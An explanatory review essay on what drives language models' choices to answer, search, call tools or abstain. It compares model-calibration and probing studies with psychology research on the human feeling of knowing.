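# Familiarity and self-assessment in language models' decisions to search, call tools or abstain

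## The choice between answering, looking it up and declining

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It learns many facts during training but stops adding to them when training ends. Developers therefore connect models to tools they can call while working, such as a web search or a calculator. A model with tools can answer a question from what it learned in training, seek help by getting information from any outside source, including a person, or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know".

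Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms, and then which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi last Tuesday. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) uses nearly the same two questions to introduce a test of commercial assistants. The first answer, the Arms Trade Treaty, is textbook knowledge, but the price fall appeared in a single day's market report, published after the models' training had ended.

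Searching for the treaty is a needless call, because the model could have answered reliably alone. The search takes time and money, and it can make the answer worse, because the model writes its answer around whatever pages come back. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, describe 500 entities from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it, and used another language model to score the facts. Of the 150 descriptions that scored high without search, 48 got worse with it. Of the 350 weaker ones, 154 improved.

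Failing to search for the metal price is a missed call. The model may well guess gold, since Indian dealers quote gold by the 10 grams, and the guess may even be right. But the answer reads just like the one about the treaty, so the person who asked can't tell that this one is a guess. Declining can also be a mistake. If the model declines the treaty question, it withholds an answer it had. Declining the metal question is honest but unhelpful, because a search would probably have found the answer.

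### Three separate questions

Discussions of this behaviour often conflate three questions. The first is whether the decision is fast, meaning that the model makes it before writing any reasoning or retrieving an answer. The second is whether the decision rests on familiarity, meaning how well the model knows the question's terms, regardless of whether it knows the answer. The third is whether the decision is well calibrated, in the broad sense that the model answers when it would be right and seeks help or abstains when it would be wrong.

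To test speed, an experimenter has to take a measurement at a known moment, such as just before the first word of the reply. To test for familiarity, they need questions that contain equally well-known names but whose answers differ in how well known they are. To test calibration, they need an answer key and a run without tools, to measure how often the model succeeds unaided.

A decision based on familiarity can be quick or slow. A quiz player who answers whenever the name is familiar decides quickly, and may do fairly well, because facts about much-discussed people are repeated more often. A model could write three paragraphs of reasoning that amount to "this name is famous", which would be slow but still based on familiarity. People have a quick judgement of this general sort, called the feeling of knowing, in which they often predict that they will recognise an answer they cannot recall.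 *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) cautiously compares this finding with language models' ability to verify facts they fail to produce.

### What the decision could rest on

The model might base this choice on familiarity. A well-known name would trigger a stronger internal response (a familiarity signal) than an obscure one, and a strong signal would make the model more likely to answer. This would take little computation because the model wouldn't have to find the answer before deciding. It goes wrong on a question like "What was Marie Curie's shoe size?", where the name is very familiar but the fact is probably not in the model.

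Self-assessment, an estimate of whether the model can answer this question correctly, should be low for the shoe size. The best evidence that models use something like this comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, of how closely outside documents matched the question, or of features of the wording. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

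That experiment also separates speed from familiarity, because GPT-4o's choice followed its confidence in an answer even though it had to reply with a single digit and had no room for written reasoning. But the result is less decisive against familiarity than it looks. None of the rival measures captured how familiar GPT-4o was with the name in the question, and a familiar name may be one of the things that raises confidence.

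The remaining possible explanation is that the model searches out of trained habit, without estimating anything. If training rewarded searching on certain prompts, the model may search whenever a prompt resembles them, even if the only resemblance is the word "latest" or the availability of a search tool. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of news questions with a time cue such as a year or "recent", against 82% of those without one. They sorted existing questions by whether they had a cue, rather than adding or removing it, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The presence of a tool seems to have a starker effect on some models. On the entity task of Wu and colleagues, the small Llama 3.2 called the search tool every time and Mistral 3.1 never did.

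In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert whose accuracy and price the prompt stated. Adding to the prompt that the expert replies after 0 seconds, which doesn't affect the score, raised the consultation rate by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points in five of the seven models.

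A habit can be a reasonable policy. For example, the word "latest" is a fair hint that a fact learned in training is out of date. The three bases can also operate together in one model, which makes it hard to infer any of them from behaviour alone.

### When searching pays

Whatever the decision rests on, it helps to know what a good one would be. Let a right answer be worth B and a wrong one cost L. The model is right with probability p if it answers alone and with probability q if it searches first, and a search costs c whatever it turns up. The expected payoffs are:

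- answering alone: pB − (1 − p)L = p(B + L) − L
- searching first: qB − (1 − q)L − c = q(B + L) − L − c

The −L at the end of the first line also appears in the second, so it cancels. Dividing what remains by B + L gives the rule: answer directly when

p ≥ q − c/(B + L).

The last term is the penalty for searching divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. With B = 1, L = 4, q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.1/5 = 0.93. If wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), it drops to 0.95 − 0.1/1 = 0.85. A model that is 90% sure should therefore search in the first case, where the expected value is 0.65 for searching and 0.50 for answering, and answer in the second, where it is 0.85 for searching and 0.90 for answering.

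Suppose abstaining scores 0. With no tool, answering is worthwhile when p(B + L) − L is at least 0, that is, when p ≥ L/(B + L). For B = 1 and L = 4, this threshold is 0.8. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) choose a confidence target t first and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering beats "I don't know" exactly when confidence exceeds t. A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4. With no penalty, the target is 0 and a guess never scores worse than declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which they argue keeps models guessing.

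When the search tool is available again, the model in this example should never abstain, because searching has an expected value of 0.65 however little the model knows. If searching led to a right answer only 80% of the time, its expected value would be 0.8 × 5 − 4 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the best policy would be to answer at p ≥ 0.8 and otherwise decline. This assumes that the model must answer after searching. If it can still decline when a search finds nothing useful, searching is worth more.

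The quantity q is the chance that this model gets this question right after searching, so it includes the risk that a poor page turns a right answer into a wrong one. For the treaty question, q may be lower than p, in which case even a free search is a mistake. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish need from utility. Need depends on the model and the task, while utility also varies with the quality of the tool's results and the model's skill at using them. They found utility much harder to predict.

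Neither probability has to be exact, because an error matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves this and illustrates it with failed software tests. Blaming a random glitch loses two hours if the new code was at fault, withdrawing the code loses one hour if it was not, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. Asking loses the least time on average when the probability that the code is faulty is between 0.125 and 0.75. An estimate of 0.3 that should have been 0.5 therefore does no harm, but an estimate of 0.8 that should have been 0.7 leads to withdrawing the code when asking would have been better.

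The rule describes good decisions, but models may not compute it. You et al. tested seven models using the version with B = 1 and L = 0. At the largest penalty for consulting the expert, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, while a wrong answer of the model's own scored 0. All seven models consulted the expert on some questions anyway, one of them on 94.1% of trials. Every model consulted the expert more often when its confidence was lower, so self-assessment had some influence, but the penalty had much less effect than it should have. Difficulty with the arithmetic may be part of the reason. When given the accuracies and the penalty as bare numbers, the models picked the better action on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 83.4% to 99.7% when the prompt supplied both expected scores.

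### Calibration and discrimination

A gate is a rule that turns a score into a decision, such as the threshold of 0.8 above. It works as intended only if the score behaves like a probability. Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank the questions a model can answer above those it cannot. The ten invented questions below show how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

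| Question | Model's confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right |
| B | 0.98 | right |
| C | 0.97 | right |
| D | 0.96 | right |
| E | 0.95 | wrong |
| F | 0.94 | right |
| G | 0.93 | wrong |
| H | 0.92 | wrong |
| I | 0.91 | wrong |
| J | 0.90 | wrong |

The average confidence is 0.945 but the model got only half the questions right, so its calibration is very poor. Its ranking, however, is nearly perfect. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and only the pair E and F is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

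With no tool and L = 4, a gate at 0.8 lets all ten answers through, for a payoff of 5 − 20 = −15. Declining every question would have given 0, and a gate between 0.95 and 0.96 would have passed only A to D and given 4. The scores therefore separated these four correct answers from the rest, but they were poorly calibrated. A score of 0.5 for every question would have the opposite problem, because it would be perfectly calibrated here but would not distinguish one question from another.

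Bad calibration is often easy to repair by rescaling the scores, but a rescaling that keeps them in order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The best constant, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, was 4.1, which means the original probabilities were far too extreme.

Learning more facts doesn't automatically make a model better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on new facts and checked each model's yes-or-no judgements of whether it could answer questions against its actual answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, rose from 39% to 51%, but the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Fu and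 colleagues call a "yes" followed by a wrong answer an illusion, and a "no" on a question the model would have got right an omission. If the model has tools, an illusion can lead it to skip a call it needs, while an omission can lead it to make an unnecessary one.

### Reading and changing what happens inside a model

Confidence scores come from a model's output, but researchers can also use its internal state. A model breaks text into small pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. To build one that predicts whether the model will answer correctly, a researcher runs many questions through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer, labels each question by whether the model's answer was correct,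 and fits the classifier to predict the label. AUROC on new questions then measures how well the probe ranks questions the model answers correctly above those it gets wrong.

A high AUROC shows that a property can be predicted from the model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give two main reasons. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, and later layers may not use what the probe detects. Both problems apply to tool use. Models tend to be right about famous people, so a probe trained to predict correct answers could do well by detecting how famous the name is. The model's decision to search might depend neither on fame nor on whether its answer would be correct.

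A probe may decode information that the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed experiments in which removing a property that probes decoded well did not always hurt the model's performance much. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case from models that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping in activations from another picture no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes found little there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats a probe's success as a hypothesis that still has to be tested with an intervention.

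Steering is one such intervention. The researcher averages the activations from cases with a property and from cases without it. The difference between the averages is a direction, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model works on new questions. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, using a direction computed from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

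This is strong evidence that something in that direction drives abstention, but it is less certain what the direction represents. Kumaran and colleagues chose their cases by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction may reflect a tendency to abstain as well as any estimate of being right. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that steering can disturb several features at once and that a direction found on one task may not work on another.

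An engineer who wants a better gate can use a probe that only correlates with success, provided the correlation holds on the questions users ask. Wu and colleagues built small classifiers on this principle, and for most of the models they tested, the classifiers predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the models' own reports did. Explaining why a model searched requires an intervention as well as a correlation.

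## How people sense that they know an answer before they retrieve it

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still be sure they would recognise it in a list. Psychologists have studied this feeling of knowing since the 1960s. They have timed the judgement, made questions feel more familiar without teaching anyone the answers, and compared what people expected to remember with what they later remembered.

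### Hart's method and the idea of direct access

The standard procedure comes from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). People try to recall the answers to a set of questions, judge whether they would recognise each answer they failed to recall, and then take a multiple-choice test on those questions. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgements predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) used the same kind of judgement to predict how well people would relearn the answers and identify them perceptually.

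In the first theory of the feeling of knowing, Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is in memory even when they can't retrieve it. This is the direct-access view. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lets a user check whether a file exists without opening it. Hart also tied the feeling of knowing to the decision to look something up. Hart thought the monitor would save people from relearning items they already have in memory and from continuing to search memory for items they don't, for which "input can be sought that will put the item into storage".

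The direct-access view can easily explain accurate feelings of knowing, but not mistaken ones. If people directly checked whether an answer was in memory, they shouldn't feel sure they know answers that aren't there. Most later theories therefore treat the feeling as an inference from cues, and they disagree mainly about which cues people use.

Koriat also found a flaw in the procedure. Suppose an experimenter asks which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. If someone says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognise the right answer, which reveals that their first answer was wrong. The experimenter typically doesn't ask this of someone who says "Andorra", so the procedure leaves out correct answers, even though both people may feel equally sure. In later experiments, Koriat asked people for a judgement on every question, whether or not they had given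 an answer.

### Familiarity with the question

In 1987 the psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that people get a rapid feeling of knowing from the question itself, before they search their memory, and use it to choose how to answer. Reder borrowed the format of a game show in which contestants must decide very quickly whether they can answer. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) recall in *Knowing we know before we know* that people could make that decision considerably faster than they could start saying the answer. Reder also found that deciding and then answering took no longer in total than answering alone. This fits the idea that people make the quick decision whether or not anyone asks them to report it.

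To test whether the decision rests on familiarity, Reder had people judge how common various words were, and then put some of those words into general-knowledge questions. This prior exposure, called priming, made people more likely to think they could answer, but no more likely to recall or recognise the answer. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews this and several similar results. In one of them, priming the question strengthened the feeling of knowing after people had failed to recall an answer, while priming the answer itself generally did not. This is hard to explain if the feeling comes from a monitor that detects the answer in memory.

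The best-known evidence comes from an arithmetic study by Reder and Ritter (1992), *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* They showed people problems such as 23 × 27, which few people know by heart. Some problems came up many times, so people gradually learned their answers. On each trial, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it. The experimenters set this deadline so short that people could not retrieve the answer before choosing. Those who chose to retrieve then had 1,400 milliseconds to start answering, and those who chose to compute had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals that started in time earned much larger rewards.

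People could usually retrieve the answer when they said they could, and usually couldn't when they said they would compute it. Paynter and colleagues report an overall d′ of 2.04, where 0 means people can't tell the two kinds of problem apart and higher values mean they separate them better. Under the usual statistical assumptions, 2.04 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93.

Reder and Ritter then separately varied how often people saw a complete problem and how often they saw its parts. The quick judgement followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. Someone who had often seen 25 + 39 became more likely to claim to know 25 × 39, which they had never seen. People were as likely to choose retrieval for a practised problem with its operator switched as for the original.

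*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) found that people's choice to retrieve an answer followed how often they had seen the problem, even when they had answered it less often than others. This counts against another explanation of the earlier result, that a person who sees 25 × 39 mistakes it for the old sum and chooses to retrieve because they get an early glimpse of its answer, 64. The study's 25 participants saw some problems as often as others but had to answer them on only two of every seven appearances. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen between retrieving and computing, so these problems became familiar faster than their answers became retrievable. If people were glimpsing answers, they should have chosen to retrieve less often on these problems, but they didn't. A second experiment found the same pattern when people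 had become familiar with the problems 24 hours earlier, so the effect doesn't depend on having just seen the question.

Schunn and colleagues also consider why, if this theory is right, people would estimate whether they know an answer instead of just trying to retrieve it. The estimate is only worth making if it takes less effort than retrieval, as it does in their computer model. In the model, seeing the parts of a problem activates a representation of the whole problem, and the person decides to retrieve if that representation becomes active enough. Retrieving the answer takes a further step, which the model can skip when the problem is unfamiliar.

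Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim tested the familiarity theory in 1993 by having people learn two lists of word pairs, with some cue words appearing in both. When people failed to recall the partner of a cue from the second list, they felt more certain of knowing it if the cue had also been in the first. Repeating the partner words had no such effect. But in one of their experiments, repeating the cue also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. The repetition may therefore have made people more certain by bringing more to mind, rather than by making the cue feel familiar.

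Familiarity can also come from outside the question. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016) found that people gave higher feeling-of-knowing judgements when the cue appeared with a familiar environmental context. Familiarity also affects how people recognise that they don't know an answer. When experimenters made questions more familiar without supplying the answers, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed wrongly that they knew.

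Paynter and colleagues used the arithmetic task to find out how early the judgement begins, recording electrical activity from the scalp while people chose between retrieving and computing. The main comparison included 19 of the 35 participants, because nine never retrieved a correct answer in time and technical problems ruled out seven more. Among problems these people had seen 11 to 20 times, the signal over the front of the head was more positive when they went on to retrieve the answer correctly than when they calculated it. This difference appeared between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem came up, and a second difference followed at 300 to 550 milliseconds. *Comparing electrophysiological correlates of judgment of learning and feeling of knowing* (2019), an experiment on 60 people learning names for faces, also found signals linked to the judgement at about 200 milliseconds.

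This is good evidence that something related to the decision happens very early, but weaker evidence that it is familiarity. Both signals grew as people saw a problem more often, and Paynter and colleagues think the first reflects how easily the brain processes the problem's appearance. But the main comparison was between problems people had seen roughly equally often, and the signal still distinguished problems whose answers they could retrieve from those they calculated. Problems seen 20 times may have felt more familiar than problems seen 11 times, but an early trace of the answer would produce the same pattern. The data are also limited, with an average of about seven correct retrievals per person.

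### What comes to mind during the search

In Koriat's accessibility model, people judge whether they know an answer by how much partial information comes to mind when they search for it, and how easily it comes. Someone trying to recall a name, for example, might think of its first letter, its rhythm, the place where they last heard it, or similar names. If nothing comes to mind now, they expect that nothing will later. On this account, the judgement requires at least the beginning of a search, much as a language model's written reasoning produces partial information before the final answer.

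Under this model, wrong fragments should raise the feeling of knowing as much as correct ones do. People have no independent way to check a fragment, because that would require the answer they are looking for.

Koriat tested this with strings of nonsense letters. People studied a string, wrote down as many letters as they could remember, and then estimated their chance of recognising the full string among similar ones. Their estimates rose with the number of letters they had written, both correct and incorrect. When the number of letters was the same, people who started writing sooner gave higher estimates.

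The feeling was nevertheless a fairly good predictor of recognition. Koriat measured this with gamma, a correlation based on pairs of strings in which a person recognised one but not the other and gave the two different estimates. Gamma is the share of those pairs in which the recognised string got the higher estimate, minus the share in which the other string did. In the first experiment gamma averaged 0.55, so the estimates ranked about 78% of such pairs correctly. The number of letters people wrote down, right or wrong, had a gamma of 0.58. This count predicted recognition as well as the feeling did, so there was no sign that people had any extra information about what was in their memory.

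Having a lot come to mind is usually a good sign that a person knows the answer, because what comes to mind is more often right than wrong. The model predicts that the feeling of knowing will mislead people on questions that bring up mostly wrong material. Koriat (1995) found that on such deceptive questions, the people who felt surest of recognising the answer were less likely to recognise it.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe Israeli participants who were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but about 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. When another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in, nobody offered an answer, and people rightly felt that they didn't know. Both questions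 have the same fifty possible answers, but people started considering them only when the name was famous.

The claim that only the amount of information matters is probably too strong. In later experiments with younger and older adults, the quality of the partial information also affected the judgement. The direct-access view still has some support too. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* tracked people's eyes as they tried to remember which face went with a scene. Higher judgements were associated with signs that people were processing the scene more easily, and with faster glances at the correct face in the later test. The experimenters took the faster glances as an indirect sign of access to the answer.

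### A two-stage model

The Yale example suggests that familiarity and accessibility both matter, and that familiarity comes first. Koriat and Levy-Sadot turned this into a model. A question first produces a quick feeling of knowing that depends mainly on how familiar its terms are. If the feeling is weak, the person says "don't know" and stops. Otherwise, they start a deliberate search, and whatever comes to mind raises or lowers the initial feeling. At this stage, people respond to how much comes to mind, whether or not the pieces agree. Later, they may examine the content and reason about whether they are likely to know the answer.

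To test the model, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four, varying familiarity and accessibility independently. In one set, people had to name either the composer or the choreographer of a ballet, which was either *Swan Lake* or the much more obscure *The Legend of Joseph*. The ballet affected how familiar the question was, and the profession affected how many candidates were likely to come to mind, since most people can list more composers than choreographers. In a preliminary study, students rated the familiar names at 9.0 out of 10 on average and the unfamiliar ones at 2.8. Given 40 seconds, they listed about seven members of the large categories and two of the small ones.

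Forty other students then tried to answer the questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25% (pure chance) to 100%. Their estimates averaged 49% for questions with a familiar name and 33% for those with an unfamiliar one. Category size had a smaller effect. Estimates averaged 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones, and most of that difference came from questions with familiar names. The model predicts this pattern because people who don't recognise the ballet don't start going through composers, so it hardly matters how many composers they know.

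People also recalled slightly more answers to the familiar questions in large categories, so their higher expectations could have reflected real knowledge. To check this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot looked separately at eight sets of questions for which nobody had recalled a correct answer, and found the same pattern. Familiarity raised people's expectations by 16 percentage points. On the final test, however, they chose the right answer 27.6% of the time, barely above chance, and did no better on familiar names than on unfamiliar ones.

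If familiarity acts early and accessibility later, as the model proposes, a rushed judgement should depend on familiarity alone. In the next experiment, 60 students previewed the questions and decided which ones should count towards their score in a later two-option test. They would gain a point for each right answer on a chosen question and lose a point for each wrong one. Half the students decided as soon as they had read the question, and the other half had to wait until 10 seconds had passed. A further 20 students then did a faster version, in which the computer displayed their response time after each question and they tried to beat it. The percentages below are the share of questions people chose to count.

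| When people decided | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible (about 1.7 seconds) | 67.8% | 35.2% | 55.4% | 47.6% |
| Immediately (about 2.2 seconds) | 60.3% | 21.9% | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| After 10 seconds | 69.5% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 40.4% |

Familiarity had a large effect at every speed. It also made people faster to say yes and, if anything, slower to say no. But category size mattered even in the fastest condition, which the model had not predicted. After 10 seconds, category size again mattered most for familiar names, while in the quick conditions its effect was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar names. This pattern supports the model only weakly, because the difference between the immediate and delayed groups was not statistically significant.

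Koriat and Levy-Sadot responded by dividing accessibility into two parts. Some associations arise automatically while a person reads the question, so they can affect even a rushed judgement. Others come only from a deliberate search, which requires a familiar name. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Schwartz and Smith had also found the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, where the amount of available information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot could not explain the conflict. The early effect of familiarity is therefore much better established than the exact way accessibility builds on it.

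### How far to trust the feeling

Across many experiments, the feeling of knowing predicts later memory better than chance but far from perfectly, and its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. People discriminated very well in the arithmetic task, where Paynter and colleagues found a d′ of 2.17, close to Reder and Ritter's 2.04. Paynter and colleagues describe their participants as well calibrated, but d′ measures discrimination rather than calibration. People learned the answers in that task by seeing the problems repeatedly, so familiarity was usually a reliable guide.

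Koriat and Levy-Sadot's questions broke the link between familiarity and knowledge, and people bet badly on them. A right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so a bet was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Students who decided immediately bet on 60% of the questions with familiar names, but they got only about 45% of such questions right on the test, and did no better on those they had bet on than on those they had declined. They lost roughly a tenth of a point per bet on average. The test was deliberately hard, with the most common mistake from the earlier experiment as the wrong option. Familiarity would be a better guide on everyday questions, since people usually know more about things they have often come across.

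If the feeling is only moderately accurate, it may still be worth using. Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, make this case with a mathematical model of when to stop searching memory. At any moment, it pays to continue if

probability of recall × value of recall > expected cost of searching.

People don't know how strong a memory is until they have tried to retrieve it. Callaway and colleagues treat recall as progress towards a threshold. At each step, progress changes by a random amount whose average is the strength of the memory, and the person recalls the item when progress crosses the threshold. A strong memory reaches the threshold quickly, while a weak one may take too long to be worth waiting for.

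The person can observe the progress but not v, so they have to estimate v from the progress made so far and from what they expected at the start. The model's version of the feeling of knowing is this running estimate:

estimate of v = (z/σ² + m/s²) / (t/σ² + 1/s²).

Here m is the strength the person expected before starting, s² is how uncertain that expectation was, and σ² is how much progress varies from step to step. Suppose someone expects a strength of 0.5, with s² = 1 and σ² = 4. After 4 steps they have made 0.8 units of progress, a rate of 0.2 per step. Their estimate is (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.35, halfway between the expected strength and the observed rate. After 12 steps at the same rate, it falls to (0.6 + 0.5)/(3 + 1), or about 0.28. As the search goes on, the initial expectation counts for less, and at some point the person should give up.

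The best time to stop searching is harder to calculate than the inequality suggests, because a person who searches for another second can still stop after that. Callaway and colleagues therefore treat the search as a sequence of choices, in which the value of continuing includes the option to stop later.

The model predicts that when people find an answer, they find it faster if the memory is strong, and that when they fail, they search longer if the memory seemed strong, because the search looked worth the effort. Earlier experiments had found both effects, but in those experiments the long search might have caused the strong feeling, since people may infer that they know something from having spent a long time searching for it. Callaway and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the strength of each memory before the search began. In their first experiment, people gave up sooner on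 weaker memories. In their second, people could choose which of two memories to search for and prioritized the stronger one. The model predicted the direction of these effects well and their size moderately well.

This supports the idea that people use the feeling sensibly, but it doesn't show where the feeling comes from. For simplicity, Callaway and colleagues assumed in their model that people observe their own progress directly. A person who relied on the familiarity of the question would also search longer for stronger memories, provided familiar things were usually the ones they remembered. On a question like the one about Yale, relying on familiarity would keep them searching for an answer they don't know.

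### Asking for help and saying "I don't know"

All these experiments are about how people use their own memory. Outside the laboratory, someone who is unsure can also look the answer up, ask another person or admit that they don't know. These choices usually come after the person has thought of a possible answer, so researchers measure confidence in that answer instead of the feeling of knowing.

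Four experiments with Israeli students and online volunteers compared asking for help with withholding an answer. Participants answered questions such as the year of the first Nobel Prize by giving a range, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Depending on their group, they then had some or all of three options: submit the answer, ask for help, or say "I don't know". They gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for asking for help. Saying "I don't know" did not change their score. In most of the experiments, the help was a multiple-choice version of the question with four options.

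People tended to say "I don't know" or ask for help when their confidence was low, but confidence was more weakly related to asking for help. The experimenters measured both relationships with gamma correlations, calculated for each person. A value of −1 would mean that people always gave up on the answers they were least sure of. The values were close to −1 for saying "I don't know" and ranged from about −0.15 to −0.70 for asking for help. This difference was marginal in the first experiment but clear in the other three, including two in which people earned money for accurate answers.

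The payoffs may be part of the reason. If p is again the chance of being right alone and q the chance of being right after getting help, answering alone is worth 4p − 2 on average and asking for help is worth 4q − 3. With four options, someone who has no idea has a q of 0.25, so asking for help is worth −2, the same as a wrong answer given alone. Asking for help is better than saying "I don't know" only when q is above 0.75, which requires knowing enough to rule out most of the options. A sensible person would therefore ask for help when they half know the answer and decline when they know nothing. People who had all three choices did roughly this. On average, they were more confident when they asked for help than when they said "I don't know", and most confident when they submitted an answer.

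But the payoffs can't fully explain the difference. In the last experiment, the help was an answer supposedly given by an earlier participant who had done better than 80% of the others. Such an answer is useful even to someone with no idea, yet asking for help was still less closely tied to confidence than saying "I don't know" was. The experimenters suggest that people also ask out of curiosity or to check whether they were right, and hold back to be independent or save time. The option to say "I don't know" reliably made the answers people submitted more accurate, while the option to ask for help clearly did so only in the last experiment.

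The feeling of knowing might encourage people to search as well as reassure them that they needn't. Michalkova, Parra Rodriguez and Moshfeghi (2024), in *Understanding Feeling-of-Knowing in Information Search*, recorded brain activity as people processed pieces of information and reported whether they knew the answer, felt that they knew it, or did not know. Brain activity did not differ significantly between people's reports of a feeling of knowing and their reports of not knowing. Michalkova and colleagues conclude that both states involve noticing a gap in one's knowledge. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, but it would make sense for someone with an answer on the tip of their tongue to look it up.

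Internet access may change what people say they know. Evan Risko, Amanda Ferguson and David McLean asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, with and without internet access. Participants said whether they knew each answer, and those with access had to look it up if they said they didn't. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, people with access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know, but the answers they gave without searching were more accurate.

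The internet could have this effect without weakening people's knowledge or their sense of it. Easy searching raises the confidence people need to answer alone, so they should give fewer and better answers. The researchers similarly suggest that being wrong may seem less acceptable when the answer is a few clicks away, and that people may enjoy checking. However, in some contexts the people with access also reported feeling that they knew less, which a stricter standard for answering doesn't fully explain.

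People with internet access can also have a feeling about whether an answer can be found online, sometimes called a feeling of findability. This is a judgement about q instead of p. Someone can be certain that they don't know yesterday's gold price in New Delhi and also certain that a search will find it. If they don't know a neighbour's shoe size, they can expect a search to be useless. For many questions the two feelings probably rise together, because famous subjects are both easier to remember and better covered online. A familiar name could then make someone more confident of both answering unaided and finding the answer online, without helping them decide whether to search.

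## How language models register that a name is familiar

Before a language model begins to write its answer, it has processed every name in the question, and its activations differ between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. Researchers have found this familiarity signal in several families of models. In a few models, they have altered the signal and made the model invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Most of this work measures "refusal", which here means abstaining for lack of information, not turning down a harmful request.

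### Predicting what a model knows before it answers

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate whether they could answer a question before answering it, and argued that large models "mostly know what they know". Many researchers have since trained probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that these probes are often 80 to 90% accurate, but that a probe can do well just by using the wording of the question. For example, if a test mixes easy questions with questions about recent events, a mention of 2025 is a good clue that the model will fail.

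In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models only the words "This document describes" and a name, such as Napoleon, with no question. They recorded the activations at the end of the name and trained a probe on them to predict what share of questions about that name the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 names with about five questions each. On names not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Predicted accuracy was also lower for names on which the model hedged more often. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain names, the predicted accuracy for those names rose.

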